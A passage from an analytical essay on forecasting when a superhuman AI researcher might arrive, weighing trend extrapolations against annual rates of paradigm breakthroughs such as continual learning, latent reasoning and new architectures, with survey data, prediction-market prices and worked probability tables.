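Three months later, the trend forecasts became even shorter. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had put his median for the same milestone in late 2028. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

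The authors used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Linear growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| AI's growing contribution per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July to December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
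| Exponential growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods includes a new paradigm as a step. The first method also assumes that faster AI research explains what METR found. It uses only those simulations from the existing model in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In most of the few that qualify, AI already has good research taste, so they predict further rapid acceleration.

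If some of Anthropic's acceleration came from a newly discovered method, this filter would wrongly count the discovery's effect as evidence that AI is better at research than it is, and project that extra ability forward. METR's tentative view that AI caused most of the acceleration makes this less likely, though Tadepalli disputes that view. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, also moves the predicted date later.

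Lifland and colleagues considered whether different inputs or changes to their model's structure could explain why the outcome had been so unlikely under the model, but they reached no firm conclusion. A model without a breakthrough term can account for such an outcome only through the processes it already contains.

#### What a breakthrough rate adds to a short forecast

When the trend forecast is this short, a separate breakthrough rate has little time to change the result. With Kokotajlo's minimum delay of one year, a discovery made on the day of the update, 10 November 2026, would produce superhuman coders in November 2027 at the earliest. If, for example, the trend gives an 80% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, adding breakthroughs at 8% a year with the same delay raises that chance to only about 82%. The same addition would raise a 25% chance to about 32%.

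The delay may be getting shorter, because AI now does more of the engineering needed to scale a method up. An 8% rate would add about three percentage points to a trend forecast of 60% by the end of 2027 if the delay were three months, and about half a point if it were one year.

New methods might still be necessary for the trend to continue. In an earlier online discussion, one participant thought that existing approaches could make AI researchers ten times as productive, but that full automation would probably need some qualitatively different components. They thought researchers might find these components quickly once AI had accelerated their work, and that the components might look no more dramatic than putting an LLM in a loop so it can act as an agent. On this view, the trend forecast already depends on discoveries, and adding a separate rate for them would partly count them twice.

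A deliberate slowdown could make a separate annual rate for breakthroughs important again. The paper calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If these measures stopped very large training runs but allowed small experiments, they would delay the trend more than they delayed the search for new designs. There would then be more years in which a breakthrough could change the forecast, though the agreement might also limit its use.

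### Forecasters who expect longer timelines

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without any slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He points out that past observations are noisy and that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date greatly. AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on a recent acceleration, so this criticism applies to all of its methods to some extent.

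Broader groups of forecasters have given later dates, although most of these forecasts predate METR's report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which researchers checked and revised. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. The median date for the full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116.

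The review places central estimates from prediction markets and computing-based models in the 2030s. In December 2025, AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from the sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Different definitions explain part of the gap, but Sarma and colleagues report that people disagree even when they share a definition and look at the same data. The wording of a question alone can move survey answers by ten to fifteen years.

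Surveys and markets don't separate breakthroughs from the trend, because each participant combines the two privately. Their medians still limit how high a breakthrough rate someone who accepts them can consistently believe in. If the chance of AI coming to outperform people at everything is the same each year and adds up to 50% between 2023 and 2047, it is about 2.8% a year, and that includes progress on trend as well as every possible breakthrough. Someone who accepted the 2047 median could still believe in an 8% annual chance of a breakthrough to superhuman coders, but they would have to think that most such breakthroughs leave AI many years short of outperforming people at everything. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the opposite, since in their models AI that automates coding speeds up the remaining research.

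## Arguments over whether any rate can be defended

Surveys and trend lines are consistent with both 8% and 0.3% a year. People who argue for a particular rate mostly disagree about how close the next method is and how quickly a company could start using it.

### The case for a high rate

One argument is that a suitable method may already exist in outline. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research may have brought continual learning through weight updates closer than people assume. AGI could come early if the techniques scale and no other major obstacle appears.

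People who have run AI companies disagree about how likely that is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, while Dario Amodei has been more optimistic.

Promising papers are weak evidence that a breakthrough is close. In 2025, after seeing the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and similar designs, one forum writer gave a 75% chance that within six months a new model of this kind would match GPT-4's language ability with at most a tenth as many parameters. One reader put the chance at 10%, and another thought the chance of any new architecture surpassing transformers within two years was close to 1%. After ARC Prize showed that an ordinary transformer did about as well as the new design, the forum writer also considered the prediction less likely.

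A sceptic in that discussion pointed out that almost none of the promising designs had shown results in language. A defender replied that many of them might compete with transformers if companies invested in them, but that companies won't take the risk while transformers keep producing good results. If the defender is right, the designs lack language results mainly because nobody has tried to get them.

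Another argument, made by Steven Byrnes, is that researchers now have much cheaper computing, better software and many more specialists than in 2018. A commenter objected that engineers have tuned much of this for the current kind of AI. Byrnes answered that software built for cloud computing in the early 2010s later helped deep learning. These resources probably help most with methods that resemble existing ones, and a trend forecast is most likely to include those methods already.

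Being confident that a better method exists also gives forecasters little basis for estimating when someone will find it. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as large an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs. Someone could agree with him and still think researchers have only a 0.3% chance of finding it this year.

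### The case for a low rate

The commenter who suggested 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027 defended that rate mainly by arguing that neuralese, continual learning and new forms of memory would probably require changes to a model's architecture, which companies can't easily make in a short time. A new architecture usually means a new pretraining run and new software to train and run the model efficiently.

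This argument about delay is compatible with frequent discoveries. Suppose researchers have an 8% chance of a discovery each year, and each discovery takes 2.9 years to reach a working frontier model. The chance of an effect within three years is then 0.8%. A rate of 0.3% a year with no delay gives nearly the same chance, 0.9%. Over ten years, however, the chance is 45% with the frequent but delayed discoveries and only 3% with the constant 0.3% rate. The commenter's figure therefore can't simply be extended into the 2030s. Kokotajlo's definition would exclude methods this slow, though, because he expects superhuman coders within two years.

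Some methods also need much less change than others. OpenAI trained its reasoning models without replacing the transformer, and Ant Group converted an existing model to diffusion. Looped layers reportedly reached Astra about nineteen months after Geiping and colleagues published their version. These examples weaken the argument from integration, but they are milder forms of the candidate breakthroughs. Long latent reasoning and human-like continual learning may well take longer.

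The commenter to whom Greenblatt made his point about cheap training runs also cited the slow progress of neuroscience, an old field that still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm for intelligence, if there is one. But AI researchers developed the transformer without an explanation of how the brain works, and could find its successor the same way.

Lack of funding could also keep the rate low. In an online debate with Byrnes, the writer Yarrow Bouchard cited the AI researcher Richard Sutton's complaint that it is hard to get funding for basic research outside the mainstream. A paper with the key idea might already exist, but its author might be working on something else to earn a living. This is a reason to expect slow progress from publication to a working system, even if good ideas are common.

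### From an obscure paper to AGI in seven years

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) puts the chance of AGI within seven years at "significantly less than" 0.1%. It defines AGI strictly, as a system at least as good as people at learning from few examples, working reliably, handling new problems and producing creative ideas. A superhuman AI coder would not necessarily count as AGI under this definition.

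Bouchard thinks AGI will come from a later paradigm rather than from scaling LLMs, but that nobody knows what that paradigm is or how long it will take to discover. Even if researchers found it soon, Bouchard considers it extremely unlikely that they would get from the first idea to a working AGI within seven years.

Byrnes replied that in 2018, LLMs were the subject of only a paper or two. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, researchers had written some 40,000 papers, and the models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who had predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. Byrnes concluded that forecasters should allow for a wide range of development times.

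Bouchard answered that the comparison fails whether or not LLMs lead to AGI. If they do, seven years were not enough to get there, and even people with short timelines expect the whole process to take nine to fourteen. If they don't, their progress shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that AGI can be reached in that time.

That reply shows that seven years may be too short but, as Byrnes pointed out, not that the probability of success within seven years is close to zero. He thought a forecaster with no better information should start near 50%, and he asked for evidence that would justify a figure below 10%. Bouchard accepted that the post had given none and described the judgement as an intuition from watching the field.

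In support of that intuition, Bouchard later added that backpropagation took about four decades to lead to AlexNet. Yann LeCun published a plan for human-level AI in 2022, and said in 2024 that carrying it out would take at least another decade and probably much more. He has good reason to be optimistic about his own plan, yet his estimate implies at least twelve years from publication. These cases are evidence that the wait is typically long, but a few examples can't rule out shorter waits.

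A simple calculation shows how much depends on the assumed range. Suppose the development time lies somewhere between a shortest value a and a longest value b, and every doubling of the time within that range is equally likely. For a below seven years and b above it, the chance that development takes at most seven years is

D = ln(7/a) / ln(b/a)

| Shortest plausible time | Longest plausible time | Chance of seven years or less |
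|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 65% |
| 2 years | 50 years | 39% |
| 5 years | 100 years | 11% |

None of these ranges gives a chance anywhere near 0.1%. A forecaster can't justify a chance that low from ignorance alone, because it requires knowing enough about AI development to rule out almost all times under seven years.

Ignorance does not support a high probability of AGI either. The percentages in the table apply only after someone has found the right idea. If there is a 5% chance that the right idea is already in print and a 39% chance of developing it within seven years, the combined chance is about 2%. Ideas published later would add a smaller amount because there would be less time to develop them. With the same 5%, the combined chance would be below 0.1% only if the chance of developing the idea within seven years were below 2%.

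Byrnes guesses that AGI would come zero to two years after a new paradigm clearly outperformed LLMs in language and problem solving. Before that, the paradigm would look like a collection of obscure papers. His guess is close to the one to two years in Kokotajlo's definition, so the two could agree on the final stage. Bouchard expects a much longer process, but he counts from the first idea.

### How little a few years can settle

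Observation could in principle decide between 8% and 0.3%, but it would take decades if no breakthrough came. Each empty year multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3% by the ratio of its probabilities at the two rates, 0.997/0.92, or about 1.08. After n such years, the evidence favours the lower rate by

(0.997/0.92)^n to 1

It takes about 29 years without a breakthrough to favour an annual rate of 0.3% over one of 8% by ten to one. A clear breakthrough in a given year is 8/0.3 times as likely at the higher rate, so it favours 8% by about 27 to one. Offsetting that evidence would take another 41 years without a breakthrough.

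| Rates compared | Empty years before the evidence favours the lower rate by ten to one | Evidence for the higher rate from a breakthrough in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 0.3% | 29 | 27 to 1 |
| 8% and 3% | 44 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 15% and 8% | 29 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 1% and 0.3% | 327 | 3.3 to 1 |

Someone who correctly believes the annual rate is 0.3% is less likely to get strong evidence for it than someone who correctly believes it is 8%. If 0.3% is right, there is a 97% chance that the next ten years will pass without a breakthrough, but that would favour 0.3% over 8% by only 2.2 to one. If 8% is right, there is a 57% chance of a breakthrough in the same period, which would be strong evidence for the higher rate.

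If the trend holds and existing methods produce superhuman coders in 2027 or 2028, the test will end early and nobody will learn how long a breakthrough would otherwise have taken. Companies also may not reveal enough for observers to tell whether a breakthrough caused the result.

#### Secrecy

*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists the architecture, size, training data and training methods of GPT-5.6 as undisclosed. The public learned of Astra's looped layers from an anonymous source. Continual learning could be even harder to notice. In October 2026, Google researchers described a method in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it has learned into longer-term weights, a phase they call sleep. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* argues that if Google adopted this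 method, the model's knowledge would change on a schedule that outsiders couldn't see.

Suppose outsiders only ever hear about half of all breakthroughs. If the true rate were 8% a year, they would hear of none in 96% of years. It would take about 59 years without news of a breakthrough, instead of 29, for the evidence to favour a rate of 0.3% over 8% by ten to one.

#### Disputed definitions

False alarms weaken the evidence that an apparent breakthrough provides about the annual rate of breakthroughs. If observers wrongly announce a breakthrough in 3% of the years without one, an announcement is only 3.3 times as likely under an annual rate of 8% as under a rate of 0.3%. Without false alarms, it would be 27 times as likely.

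Recent research shows how such a dispute could arise. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them without ordinary training. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. An enthusiastic observer could call this the first step towards continual learning, but it wouldn't count under a definition that requires lasting improvement.

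### Prediction markets

Prediction markets need written rules for such cases. On Manifold, people bet play money on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Metaculus collects forecasts directly and combines them. Both have run questions on the candidates Kokotajlo named.

#### Continual learning

Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* resolves yes only if a major conceptual advance makes general LLMs better at learning from context. Experts must widely accept the advance, and the public must have access to models that use it. Neither a striking paper nor improvement from scaling is enough on its own. The price was 40% in October 2025, but only a dozen or so people had traded. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, dated June 2026, gives 17% for a major breakthrough by the end of 2026 and 78% by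 the end of 2027. If both numbers refer to the same event, they imply a 73% chance of a breakthrough during 2027 given none in 2026.

Manifold has a stricter question, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena is a public ranking of models based on users' preferences. To qualify, a model must update its weights automatically during or after a session, and the changes must build up over time. Saved notes and weekly retraining don't count. In May 2026 the price was 57%.

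The creator added some of these conditions in January, after noticing that Google already let customers train small additions to its models. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?* stood at 25% in March, with three traders. The deadline in its title is a year earlier than the one still given in its rules.

#### Latent reasoning

Three Manifold markets on latent reasoning could resolve differently for the same model. *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* counts any leading model that passes a vector through the same weights again before writing more text. Its creator confirmed that looped layers qualify, so OpenAI's Astra would probably count if it were the best reasoning model. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* requires a design that allows an arbitrary number of passes, so a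 limited loop may not qualify. *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* depends on whether people can follow the model's reasoning, and OpenAI says it limited Astra's looping so that they could.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* sets the threshold for neuralese at 10,000 major calculations in a row without readable text, far more than a single extra pass would add. A current model does up to about 500 in one pass, so doubling its depth would raise that to at most about 1,000, a tenth of the threshold.

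Traders seem to have paid little attention to these differences. In April 2026 they gave a 39% chance that the broad definition would be met by January 2027, and in December 2025 traders on the stricter neuralese market had given 38% for the same date. The stricter market had only seven traders, and its prices implied a 5% chance that its definition would be met in the last 18 days of 2025. At a constant rate, that is equivalent to about 65% a year, but the same market implied 35% for all of 2026. Low prices can stay too high because betting against an unlikely event ties up money for a small gain.

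#### New architectures

The Manifold market *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* resolves to yes if a design meaningfully different from a standard transformer appears by the end of 2026. The model must also be much better in some important respect and roughly equal on most other tasks. Diffusion models can qualify. In May 2026 the market probability was 28%, but an automated trader argued that Mamba-3, which carries forward a summary of earlier text instead of looking back at every word, already met all the conditions. Another trader told it to check the criteria again.

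Questions about whether transformers will remain dominant have a longer record. In December 2024, traders on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* gave a 32% chance of a shift as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers. A month later, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* gave 13% for a similar event by December 2025. By late 2025 the figures had fallen to 3% on Manifold and 6% on Metaculus, so traders and forecasters saw almost no sign of the shift.

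The two sites also disagreed about how likely transformers were to lose their lead by the start of 2027. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) put the chance at 2% in November 2025, while Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* put it at 36% in April 2026. The different dates and slightly different wording could explain part of this eighteenfold gap, but hardly all of it.

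#### What the prices imply for a breakthrough rate

Any of these events could happen without leading to superhuman coders. To get from a market price to Kokotajlo's rate, a forecaster has to multiply the price by the chance that the event leads to superhuman coders within two years. If a qualifying advance had a 30% chance of happening each year, 27% of such advances would have to lead to superhuman coders for a rate of 8%, but only 1% for a rate of 0.3%. The whole difference between the two rates comes from that fraction, which the markets don't price.

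### Whether to give a number

Bouchard cites the physicist David Deutsch's point that predicting the content of new science amounts to creating it, which would make it nearly pointless to put probabilities on undiscovered methods. But forecasters can estimate how often discoveries happen without describing them, just as an insurer can estimate the number of fires without knowing which houses will burn. Insurers have long records, though, and AI has had few comparable breakthroughs. Deutsch's point is also hard to reconcile with a probability below 0.1%, because that figure is itself a confident forecast about undiscovered science.

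A forecaster who declines to give a rate still has to publish a date. If the forecast has no term for breakthroughs beyond the trend, that date is the same as if the rate were zero. Hardly anyone in this debate, not even the commenter who suggested 0.3%, believes the rate is zero. A forecaster can reasonably leave the term out if the trend already includes breakthroughs of the expected size, but should say that it does.

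Giving a precise figure can also hide how uncertain it is. Kokotajlo offered his 8% tentatively, but that doubt is lost once someone puts 0.08 into a formula and gets 34.1% over five years. The decimal place comes from the arithmetic and doesn't reflect how well anyone knows the rate.

A rough number can be good enough for a decision. Byrnes argues that a serious threat can justify preparation at a probability of 10%, 1% or sometimes less. Ignoring delays, even 0.3% a year adds up to more than 1% over five years, so someone who would act at 1% can do so whichever of the disputed rates is right. The dispute still matters to someone who would act only at 10%.

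A range avoids some of the false precision. The table shows the chance of superhuman coders within five years for three illustrative trend forecasts, assuming that breakthroughs are independent of the trend and take two years to have an effect.

| Annual breakthrough rate | Trend forecast of 10% | Trend forecast of 40% | Trend forecast of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.3% | 11% | 41% | 80% |
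| 1% | 13% | 42% | 81% |
| 3% | 18% | 45% | 82% |
| 8% | 30% | 53% | 84% |
| 15% | 45% | 63% | 88% |

The choice of rate hardly matters when the trend forecast is 80%, and a forecaster would do better to spend the time checking the trend. But when the trend forecast is 10%, raising the rate from 0.3% to 8% almost triples the result, so publishing a single figure would hide most of the uncertainty.

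The same test should vary the delay. With a 40% trend forecast and a rate of 8%, the total is 57% if the delay is one year and 49% if it is three. That eight-point difference is as large as the effect of changing the rate from 3% to 8%, although people argue much less about the delay.

A forecaster can also start from a decision and work out which breakthrough rates would change it. Suppose a government would start a costly programme only if superhuman coders were more likely than not within five years, and the trend forecast puts the chance at 40%. If superhuman coders would arrive two years after a breakthrough, a breakthrough rate of 5.9% a year would raise the total to 50%. The government then needs to judge only whether the rate is above or below about 6%. The evidence may not settle that either, but rates of 0.3%, 1% and 3% all lead to the same decision.
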